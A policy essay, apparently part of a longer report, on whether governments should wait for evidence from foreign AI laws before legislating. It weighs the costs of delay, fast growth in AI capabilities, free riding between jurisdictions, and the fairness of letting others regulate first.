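The AI law that the Labour government promised in 2024 would have made companies submit their models to the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new US administration. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and noted that Britain had also declined to sign an international AI declaration in Paris. But a senior Labour source told the *Guardian* that there were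 "no hard proposals" for the law's content, so American pressure may have delayed a bill that ministers had not yet worked out. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reports that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no separate AI bill.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, defended the country's approach to AI regulation before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). His main reasons were that existing privacy and equality laws already apply to AI, that governments regulate better when they address specific harms, and that fixed rules may suit a changing technology badly. When a member asked whether the government had finished analysing gaps in the law, Narayan could not point to an analysis that covered AI as a whole.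 He did describe one gap, chatbots that fell outside Britain's online safety law, which ministers had found partly through discussions in Parliament. Britain was learning from experience at home, but foreign AI laws were not among Narayan's main reasons for its approach.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its report, found British law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. A minister could use that as a reason to keep waiting for a better model, but the committee wanted Britain to write one.

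The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that countries should agree on principles before Britain passed an AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20 countries will reach an agreement in November 2027 and that the government has no timetable for a British bill. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before then.

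The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents human control of AI as the core principle. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham cited as his reasons a letter from the AI Security Institute about how fast capabilities were advancing, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and conversations with AI companies that were themselves becoming worried. These reasons are evidence about the technology rather than about how any law has worked.

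Britain is therefore waiting for an agreement more than for evidence, much as its bank supervisor waited for the United States. But it could gather evidence while it waits. Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. California already requires incident reports, and the EU's AI Office can already test models, so British officials could ask both how well this works before they draft a text for the G20. That evidence is unlikely to overcome President Trump's opposition, however. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham called for global standards at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

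Australia came closer to legislating. In September 2024 its government consulted the public on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, drawing partly on European and Canadian designs. Its national AI plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws and a new safety institute. By then the EU had proposed postponing its high-risk duties and Canada's bill had died. Australian ministers could see these setbacks, but they had no way to tell whether either design reduced harm.

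Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in 2022, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament, so Canada did not reject it based on evidence from other countries. Evan Solomon, appointed minister for AI that spring, then put more emphasis on helping companies adopt AI and less on regulating it.

Switzerland studied foreign laws more systematically than the other three, but its 20-country survey compared the laws' designs rather than their results. The clearest official use of experience with an AI law is probably the EU's amending regulation. Its preamble states that experience with the parts of the AI Act that already apply can guide the parts still to come. The EU, the early adopter, is also the government that has most visibly changed its rules in response to the results.

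### Why has the AI Act found so few copies?

Bologa's 2025 essay reports that few countries were following the EU's AI Act. Peru had passed laws that resembled it, Brazil and Canada were drafting similar ones, and Norway was adopting the Act itself. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. Since then, Canada has stopped looking likely to follow the EU, while Vietnam has adopted a law similar to the Act. The Act still seems to be spreading more slowly than the GDPR did, although the GDPR built on a directive that other countries had known for two decades.

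These governments may have learned something and decided against the European model. Bologa cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who finds the Act confusing because it combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law. A foreign official can learn that by reading the Act. Bologa overstates the cost, though, in saying that the Act makes start-ups pay auditors before they launch anything. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that may need an outside assessment. A company that makes hiring software will be able to assess its own product. If foreign officials rejected the Act because they expected compulsory audits for everyone, their forecast was wrong.

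American pressure is another possible explanation, and reports on the 2025 British bill support it. It fits Switzerland and Japan less well. Switzerland had preferred to build on its own law since 2023, and Japan already favoured voluntary rules when the Biden administration was promoting AI safety.

Some governments may never have wanted an AI law. Bologa notes that almost all governments accept the need to protect privacy, while many expect more benefits than risks from AI. That seems the most plausible explanation for Singapore and New Zealand, and perhaps for Britain before 2024. Such a government isn't waiting to see results. Good results from Europe would not necessarily change its mind, though Bologa thinks a scandal might.

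Timing limits how much policy learning can explain these governments' choices. Most had chosen a lighter approach by the end of 2025, two years before the Act's high-risk duties apply. They may have learned from the EU's text, its forecasts and its political difficulties, but not from the duties' effects. A regulator in another country therefore can't judge whether the Act works from how few countries have copied it, and couldn't if fifty had.

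The lack of followers may also limit how much evidence the EU produces. According to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Commission has not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because doing so could hurt Europe if other countries do not follow. Some of those countries are waiting to see results from Europe.

### When will there be evidence about effects?

Regulators can learn what a law does only if companies have to comply, someone enforces it, and someone records what happens to the people it should protect. New York City's law applied, but the city hardly enforced it. Colorado's original duties never took effect. South Korea is delaying its fines, and China publishes the number of registered services rather than the harm they cause. California has the best system for recording incidents, but its law covers only a few companies and rare events, so regulators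 may not know for many years whether safety plans prevent such events.

The first main studies of the GDPR appeared about three and a half years after companies had to comply. If research on the AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring and lending systems takes as long, the first comparable studies should appear around the middle of 2031.

A transitional rule could slow them further. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their developers change the design significantly, although most systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose hiring tools wrongly reject 10 in every 1,000 applicants, and the law halves this number for the tools it covers. If a fifth of the tools in use come under the law each year, it will cover two-fifths by December 2029. The average across all tools will have fallen only from 10 to 8, so a researcher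 could easily underestimate the law's effect.

The same rule may also help researchers, who will be able to compare tools launched just before the deadline with tools launched just after it. The GDPR did not allow this comparison because it applied to old and new services alike. Researchers will need to be careful, since a developer with a doubtful product has a good reason to launch early. The amending regulation also requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty, so foreign officials can follow individual cases long before anyone publishes a statistical study.

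In the worked example, waiting for conclusive foreign evidence stops being better than a permanent rule after five years and four months. A government that began waiting when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would pass that point in December 2029, before the first studies appear. One that begins in December 2026 would wait about four and a half years, which could be worthwhile only if the European result has more than about a 72 percent chance of settling the question at home. New York City's hiring law had been in force for more than two years when the comptroller reported, and nobody could yet say whether it had made hiring fairer there.

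## What does delay cost while AI capabilities grow quickly?

The first good studies of the EU's duties for high-risk AI, which may appear around 2031, will mostly describe tools that companies sold two or three years earlier. A regulator that waits for these studies might learn how the law worked on systems that nobody uses any more. The same lag would hardly matter for many products that change more slowly.

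### Two clocks

A government that waits for evidence about how a law works will wait years, while AI capabilities can change within months.

Even specialists have underestimated how fast AI capabilities improve. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, to resist AI "for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for earlier models.

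Mathematics is a narrow test, however, and a computer can often check the answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a broader measure called the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, then fit a curve that predicts how likely a model is to succeed at tasks of different lengths. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how quickly it works. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

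In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The true figure for the new model could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

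METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the task length would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year wait, from a week of human work to about two years. At the average pace from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, it would grow less than sixteenfold over the same wait.

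There are several reasons not to take the hundredfold figure literally:

- The task lengths are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that errors in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.
- Equal multiples are not equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
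- Models do worse when nobody can easily check the answer. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
- Real work is messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

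Naam's objection is the most important for a regulator. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its benchmark results, the 33-fold gap would only postpone each milestone by about 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would imply. A parliament shouldn't plan for AI that can do two years of unsupervised work by late 2028, but it should still expect the systems on sale then to differ a good deal from those in today's foreign trials.

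### How soon can harm follow?

Harm may follow growth in AI capabilities quickly, much later or not at all. Cyberattacks are one harm that could come quickly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

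In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combine software that security professionals wrote to test their own systems with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The resulting tools search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, also expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

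"Marked rise" gives no figure, and defenders may notice more of these attacks than of others because these tools are easy to detect. The rise is also weaker evidence for an early AI law than it first appears, because only harm that the law would have prevented counts against delaying it. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Requiring hospitals and water companies to secure their systems might therefore help more than regulating models. One country's AI law would also do little to control an open model that a foreign company has already put online.

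### Three costs of delay

Some of that harm ends once the rule takes effect. In the earlier illustration, a law cuts wrongful rejections by hiring tools from 10 to 6 in every 1,000 applicants. If such tools screen a million applications a year, a two-year delay means 8,000 more wrongful rejections. That harm is serious, but the error rate falls once the law is in force, and the delay does not leave applicants in later years worse off. The worked example already includes this harm in the benefits the country misses in the first two years.

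Other harm can't be undone. Suppose a company publishes an open model that later turns out to be very good at finding ways into hospital networks. A new law could stop the next release, but it couldn't recall the copies thousands of people already have. Kolt and colleagues compare such risks to a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. The comparison fits harms that spread through copying, such as those from a dangerous model, better than it fits biased hiring.

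In the worked example, waiting two years was worth 48 units and adopting a permanent rule at once was worth 28. If each year of delay adds an expected irreversible loss of 10 units, waiting is also worth 28 (48 − 2 × 10), and any larger loss makes it the worse choice. A loss of 10 units is large, equal to the benefit of a good rule over a whole year. But because this is an expected loss, a small chance of disaster can be enough. For example, a one in twenty chance each year of losing 200 units is an expected loss of 10 units a year. If the danger grows with capabilities and the expected loss doubles in the second year, a first-year loss of about 6.7 units is enough to make the two options equal.

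Much smaller losses can change the choice when the options are closer in value. For the doubtful rule with a 0.4 chance of being good, waiting was worth 32 and adopting it with the option of repeal was worth 30.4. An expected irreversible loss of 0.8 a year while waiting removes that 1.6 advantage.

Delay also gives firms and users time to settle into practices that are hard to change, which economists call *lock-in*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after his 2024 veto, notes that the internet's early technical choices persisted even as new risks emerged. Email, for example, originally let senders put any address in the "from" line, and engineers have been adding checks ever since.

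A bank might similarly replace its complaints department with AI agents. If a law two years later gives customers a right to a human decision, the bank has to hire and train people again. But the country bears this cost only if parliament adopts the rule. In the worked example, lock-in would therefore have to add more than 33 units (over three years of the rule's benefits) to the cost of a good rule before waiting became worse than a permanent rule. Lock-in is probably a weaker argument against delay than irreversible harm, unless lock-in makes the rule politically impossible.

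### Lessons that go out of date

Fast change also reduces what a government gains by waiting. The EU had to rework its draft AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and a country that had spent the previous year studying the old draft would have had to redo much of its work.

The value of waiting depends on *t*, the probability that a foreign result settles the question at home. Suppose that *t* would be 1 if the result were available today, but that a lesson loses half its chance of still applying each year. After two years *t* is 0.25, and waiting is worth

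8 × (2.8 + 3.2 × 0.25) = 28.8.

That is barely more than the 28 units from a permanent rule adopted immediately. The table gives the value of waiting when lessons last longer and when evidence takes longer to arrive.

| Time in which a lesson loses half its chance | Evidence after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never does | 48 | 42 | 36 |
| 4 years | 40.5 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
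| 2 years | 35.2 | 27.5 | 21.6 |
| 1 year | 28.8 | 22.4 | 18 |

Together, the two extensions weaken the case for waiting more than either does alone. If the chance of a useful lesson halves each year, an expected irreversible loss of just over 0.4 units a year is enough to make a two-year wait worse than the permanent rule.

Nobody has measured how quickly lessons about AI go out of date, and the rate must vary. Facts about models usually apply in other countries, but they probably go out of date soonest. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of its time horizon was more than twice as long. A foreign test that found Opus 4.5 harmless would have been poor evidence that Opus 4.6 was harmless too. Lessons about enforcement tend to last longer, but they depend more on local institutions. For example, New York City's lesson about relying on complaints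 should hold for as long as applicants don't know that software rejected them.

### Fast change is also a reason to wait

A rule can go out of date as easily as a lesson from another jurisdiction. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024 covered models based partly on how much computing power developers used to train them. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, over the next nine months, developers made large gains by giving models more computing power when answering questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that training a model of a given ability was becoming cheaper. A fixed threshold for training compute would have missed a growing number of capable models. Bommasani and colleagues still think that thresholds are necessary, but they want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set.

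Suppose that any AI rule stops having an effect, good or bad, five years after parliament writes it, and that parliament legislates only once in the decade. A rule adopted now is worth 5 × 2.8 = 14 units. A rule adopted in two years also has five useful years, worth 5 × 3.6 = 18 units even if the chance that foreign lessons help halves each year. A parliament that can legislate only once may therefore do better to wait if its rule will be short-lived.

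Premature rules also delay useful products, and the harm from this grows with capabilities too. If a licensing law keeps a program that reads X-rays out of hospitals for two years, patients lose more the better the program is. In the worked example, a bad rule does 8 units of harm a year. If better AI raised that to 15, a permanent rule adopted now would be worth nothing on average. Waiting for conclusive evidence would still be worth 48, because parliament would never adopt the bad rule.

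These losses are as hard to observe as the harms a rule prevents. Nobody can interview the customers of a company that never launched, and the dispute over how many apps the GDPR deterred suggests that missing AI products would also be hard to count. A legislator who sees no evidence of delayed products in a strict jurisdiction can't conclude that there were none.

Lock-in is also a reason not to legislate hastily. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices, like early technical ones, can shape a system for a long time. A law that sets up a licensing office for today's chatbots might leave that office in charge of robots and AI agents it is poorly equipped to judge.

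Kolt and colleagues would answer that governments should act early but build in ways to revise their rules. They prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. This approach addresses part of the objection, but it leaves companies uncertain about what the law requires. A government also has to know when to revise its rules. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its high-risk list or remove one, although they don't think this is necessarily a defect.

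### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI improves rapidly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

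The 2025 edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might "turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds that they may become entrenched. This describes the problem better, because a useless measure does limited damage if a government can drop it. The experts leave the choice to governments, and the law firm Wiggin notes that recommending particular policies was outside their remit.

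Bommasani and colleagues also take no position on any particular law, but they reject the idea that governments must see harm before they act. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They count simulations, historical comparisons and tests that deliberately try to make a model misbehave as evidence. A government that accepts this can learn about dangers in months. But such evidence is mostly about the technology. A simulated attack can show that a model is dangerous without showing whether a licence or an audit would make it safer, so learning which rules work is still slow.

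Evidence of AI risks can grow within months. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was published as a draft in March 2025 and in final form that June. The final version says that evidence had grown since the draft that AI could help novices with chemical and biological weapons and that people might lose control of it. For example, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was a precaution based on Anthropic's own tests, and nobody had observed an attack.

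To guard against premature rules, Bommasani and colleagues also ask policymakers to consider *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. The NCSC's findings would only partly meet this test. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the agency says the tools give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach.

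### Hiring tools and frontier models

How much a delay costs depends on the risk. Following the 2025 international report, Bommasani and colleagues list bias, scams and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those with unclear but growing evidence. The costs of delay support nearly the opposite of regulating the proven harms first and waiting for more evidence about the others.

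Legislators already know that bias exists in hiring tools and mainly need to find out which rule reduces it. Most of the harm stops when a good rule takes effect, and courts can compensate some of the people already harmed, although a lost career is hard to restore. The most useful lessons from New York City concern inspections and definitions, and these should remain useful for years. If the chance that a lesson still applies halves in four years, a three-year wait is worth 32.9 units, more than a permanent rule adopted now. Waiting about four and a half years for the first European studies of effects would lower the value to about 23.5 units. A country could therefore reasonably take two or three years over a hiring law, especially if its existing discrimination law protects applicants in the meantime, but it should not wait for proof that the European duties work.

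A long wait is harder to justify for frontier models. Evidence about today's models may be of little use in two years, and the disasters that legislators most want to prevent are so rare that a foreign law could be in force for a decade before anyone could tell whether it prevents them. Some of the possible harm is also permanent. If the chance that a lesson about these models still applies halves each year, a two-year wait becomes the worse choice once the expected permanent loss exceeds only 0.4 units a year.

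Yet rules about frontier models also go out of date fastest, and a detailed rule could block valuable products for no benefit. This is a reason not to prescribe how developers build or train their models. It is a weaker reason not to require them to report serious incidents, because that duty remains useful when model designs change. A country with no frontier developer of its own has less to gain from acting early in either case. It can set conditions for models sold to its hospitals or banks, but it has little control over how foreign companies train their models or whether those companies let anyone download them.

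## Is it fair to let others try first, and what if everyone waits?

A country that waits for foreign evidence needs another country to produce it. In the worked example, a rule with a 0.4 chance of being good was worth 32 units to a country that waited while another tried it, and 30.4 to a country that tried it with the option of repeal. If the country waits two years and nobody else tries the rule, it learns nothing, and trying the rule for the remaining eight years is worth only 22.4. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance that another country goes first is above about 83 percent.

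A government considering mandatory incident reports for frontier developers knows that another jurisdiction has gone first, because California already requires them. If no jurisdiction has tried a rule, each government has to guess whether another will.

### States as laboratories

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies and spare the other states the risk. American judges and scholars have used the image ever since to argue for leaving decisions to the states.

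Brandeis did not explain why a state would want to be the laboratory. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that it often wouldn't. A politician who tries something new may lose office if it fails, and if it succeeds, neighbouring states can copy it without taking the risk. This is *free riding*, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to produce it. The benefit here is an *informational spillover*, knowledge from one jurisdiction's trial that others can use without running their own.

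Copying another jurisdiction's law can take almost no effort. Strumpf (2002) notes in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that ten states copied California's 1931 fair trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

### Two identical states

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this problem with two states that each decide whether to try improving a policy. A trial has a fixed cost and may fail. If it succeeds, the policy's value rises by 1 unit. Both states see the results, and a state whose trial failed can adopt its neighbour's successful policy.

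Suppose the two states are identical, and a success is worth 1 to each, whether it achieves the success itself or copies it. Each trial has an independent 0.5 chance of success and lowers the payoff of the state that runs it by 0.3. A state that tries alone can expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If both try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75, so each can expect 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. But a state that waits while its neighbour tries can expect 0.5, because it has an even chance of copying a success and avoids the 0.3 loss.

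| | Neighbour tries | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| This state tries | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| This state waits | 0.5 | 0 |

Once one state runs a trial, the other does better by waiting. Together they then get 0.7, instead of the 0.9 they would get from two trials. The waiting state gains 0.05, but its neighbour loses 0.25 because it has no second trial to copy.

The loss grows with the number of states. With ten identical states and the same figures, the group would do best with five trials, for a total of about 8.2. But once one state has started a trial, no other state gains by starting its own, so the group gets a single trial and a total of 4.7.

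Every state may also end up waiting. Each would rather try alone than have no trial, since 0.2 is better than nothing, but each may hold back because it expects another to act. Suppose the states decide at the same moment, can't agree on who goes first, and are all equally likely to try. With two states, each tries with a probability of 80 percent in the model's equilibrium, which leaves a 4 percent chance that neither does. With ten states, each tries with a probability of only 11 percent, and the chance that nobody does is 31 percent. Real governments can see one another's bills and decide again next year, so these figures only illustrate the danger. But a government that expects another to act next year has one more reason to wait this year.

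Several governments have nevertheless passed AI laws, and politicians' ambitions may help explain why. *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems* (Kotsogiannis and Schwager, 2004) models two governors who both hope to become president. An able governor tries a new policy to show voters that ability, while a less able one keeps the old policy. The states can then try more new policies than a single national government would. Governments can have similar ambitions abroad, as the EU did when it set out to write the world's privacy standard.

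### Rules that neighbours don't want to copy

In Callander and Harstad's model, states can do better if they differ a little. Suppose a neighbour's successful policy suits a state less well, so copying it brings 0.8 instead of 1. Waiting while the neighbour tries is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Trying too is worth the same (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.4), so neither state gains by waiting. If both try, they get 0.8 in total, compared with 0.7 for two identical states when only one tries.

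In general, if a trial succeeds with probability *p* and costs *k*, both states are willing to try when copying loses at least

(*k* − *p*(1 − *p*)) / *p*²

of the value of a success. With the figures used here, that is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

States that differ by less than this have a reason to exaggerate their differences. If copying loses only 0.1, a state gets 0.45 by waiting while its neighbour tries and 0.425 by trying too, so one of them stops trying. To keep its neighbour trying, each state can choose a version of the policy that the neighbour would like less. Callander and Harstad show that, over a range of moderate differences, both states do this, even though each also likes its own policy less as a result. Both would be better off trying the versions they prefer, but neither can count on the other to keep trying.

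A government could make an AI law harder to copy by building it around an agency or a court procedure that its neighbours lack. There is little reason to think the laws passed so far were written with this motive. The EU, for example, has wanted other countries to adopt its rules. In an extension of their model, Callander and Harstad assume that a state benefits when its neighbour adopts the same policy. An early adopter may then move its policy closer to what the neighbour wants.

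### Harmonising after the trials

Callander and Harstad propose that a central government let the states experiment and then impose one policy on all of them. If only one trial has succeeded, every state adopts that policy. States then have an extra reason to try, because those that don't may have to adopt another state's policy. Callander gave a rough real-world example (Andrews 2015). Massachusetts introduced near-universal health insurance under Governor Mitt Romney, and President Obama and the Democrats in Congress later built its main elements into the national reform.

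Harmonising can beat leaving the states alone only if a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. Trying is more attractive when failure is likely, because a state that succeeds avoids having to adopt its neighbour's failed policy. But if success is likely, a state may succeed and still have to give up its own policy for its neighbour's. Harmonising brings no advantage in the example, where the odds are even. With ten states, it could help only if the chance of success were below 10 percent.

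Payment is a better remedy in the model. If a state has to pay its neighbour 0.1 whenever it copies a success, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as trying. With any slightly higher payment, trying is the better choice, so both states try and together get the full 0.9. Secrecy helps less, because if the early adopter withheld enough of what it had learned to reduce the value of a copy to 0.8, both states would be willing to try, but their total would be 0.8.

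In the United States, the danger is that AI rules will be harmonised before states have tried different ones. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later they were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled. If the states had obeyed, Congress would have had fewer results to learn from. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the National Governors Association wants a federal framework to cover national risks while states go on protecting consumers, workers and children. States could then still try different rules on hiring tools, but perhaps not on frontier models.

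National programmes can also put the states that went first at a disadvantage. Governing's *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms* explains that when Washington uses grants to spread a state's idea, a state without a programme can use the money to build one, but a state that already has one usually has to spend the grant on expanding it and can't use it to replace its own funding. A governor who foresees this may prefer to wait for the grant.

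No central government can impose a successful AI rule on the whole world. The closest substitute would be an international agreement, such as the one Andy Burnham wants the G20 to reach in 2027. Detailed rules agreed that early would come before most evidence about what the first AI laws achieve. An agreement on broad principles would leave countries more room to try different ways of meeting them.

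### Can free riding increase variety?

Strumpf's model usually produces too few trials, for the same reason as the other models. But he finds an exception when there are several new policies to choose from. A state learns from its neighbour's trial whether or not it runs one itself, so it may learn more by trying a different policy than by repeating the neighbour's. Free riding on one trial can therefore encourage another.

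Cai and Treisman (2007) are less hopeful in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*. In their model, when some policies look more promising than others, uncoordinated governments all try the most promising one and duplicate one another's work. A central government would spread its trials across several policies. By contrast, in the model in *Laboratories of Democracy*, where politicians care about their careers, local politicians try a wider range of policies than national ones. People learn more from these local trials than from national ones only if the districts are similar enough for a result in one to be useful in another.

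AI laws vary widely across some jurisdictions and little across others. South Korea relies on developers' own risk reviews, China registers chatbots, and New York City requires outside audits of hiring tools, so a regulator that waits can compare quite different approaches. Rules for frontier models in the United States vary much less. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Similar laws still have some value for comparison, since one state may run its reporting system better than another, and companies find them easier to follow. But regulators can't learn from three similar laws whether a quite different one would have worked better.

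### Does a waiting regulator treat others unfairly?

Economists worry that free riding leads to too few trials. Philosophers also ask whether free riding wrongs the people who do the work, which is less obvious when those people lose nothing. If Canadian officials read a study of California's law, Californians still have the study. Someone who rides a half-empty bus without a ticket also takes nothing from the other passengers, yet most people would call that unfair.

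Waiting might be unfair under the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart stated in 1955. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from others who benefited. A waiting country would violate this principle if, say, it had agreed with nine others to take turns testing AI rules and then skipped its turn. But the EU and California passed their laws separately and mainly for their own residents, so a waiting country has broken no shared rules.

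John Rawls's 1971 version requires people to do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. Officials who deliberately wait seem to have accepted the benefits, because they seek out foreign results and plan their own decision around them. It is harder to say what their part would be, since no institution has told Canada to test an AI law in return for studying Europe's.

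Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot put others under an obligation by giving them something they never asked for. He imagined a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment, and neighbours who set up a public address system and expect everyone to take a turn entertaining the street. On this view, a country owes the EU nothing when its residents get safer products because foreign companies changed them to satisfy the EU. Its government didn't ask for the change and could hardly have prevented it. The objection is weaker for a government that postponed its own law specifically to use the EU's results, though the EU did not pass its law on the understanding that others would contribute.

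In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) argues that refusing to pay for a benefit can be unfair even when nobody asked for it. In one of his examples, all but one of the people who fish in a lake agree to stop polluting it and to help pay for cleaning it up. The one who refuses says he never chose the benefit and is just carrying on as before. Cullity thinks he is being unfair, because he relies on the others to accept a burden that he exempts himself from.

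But Cullity doesn't think people owe money for every useful thing that others do for them. In another example, elves repair a man's shoes overnight and leave a bill. He may refuse to pay, even if the repair was worth the price. Cullity's principle says that someone who benefits from a scheme acts unfairly by not meeting its requirements if three conditions hold:

- The scheme leaves that person better off, even after counting the cost of taking part.
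- It would not make practically everyone worse off to treat all similar demands as binding. The elves fail this test, because life would become chaotic if people owed money for every unrequested service.
- The person is not refusing as a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

Suppose several countries set up a fund to evaluate AI laws and ask every government that uses the results to contribute according to its wealth. On this account, a rich government that used the results but refused to pay would probably be acting unfairly, because it would gain more than it paid, and most countries would not be worse off if governments generally shared research costs. A government that refused because the fund charged poor countries too much might have a legitimate objection.

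Without a scheme of this kind, a waiting regulator is closer to the man with the repaired shoes. If governments owed money for every foreign law they learned from, officials might stop reading foreign laws, and almost everybody would be worse off. Cullity also excludes benefits that fall outside a scheme's purpose. If the fisherman finds treasure inside a fish that the cleaner water kept alive, he owes nothing for the treasure. Lessons for foreign regulators also fall outside a law's purpose if that purpose is to protect people at home.

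The lake is a better comparison for rules that restrain dangerous development. If several countries agreed to stop their companies from releasing models that make cyberattacks easier, a country that stayed out would gain some of the safety while its own companies took the business. It could also undo the others' work, since a model released in one country can spread everywhere. Postponing a rule on hiring tools in order to learn from New York City's does no such damage. Cullity's principle would not by itself entitle the cooperating countries to punish the one that stayed out, because he separates whether somebody acts unfairly from who may force them to stop.

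### What each side gains and loses

Governments that regulate AI early usually expect to benefit from it. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes governments that compete through AI rules to promote their national interests. A government whose law becomes the model for others gains influence, and its companies may save money because they already comply. An early adopter that wanted to be copied has little reason to complain when another government studies its law before deciding. It may still have reason to complain if that government learns from the law and then uses weaker rules to attract the early adopter's companies.

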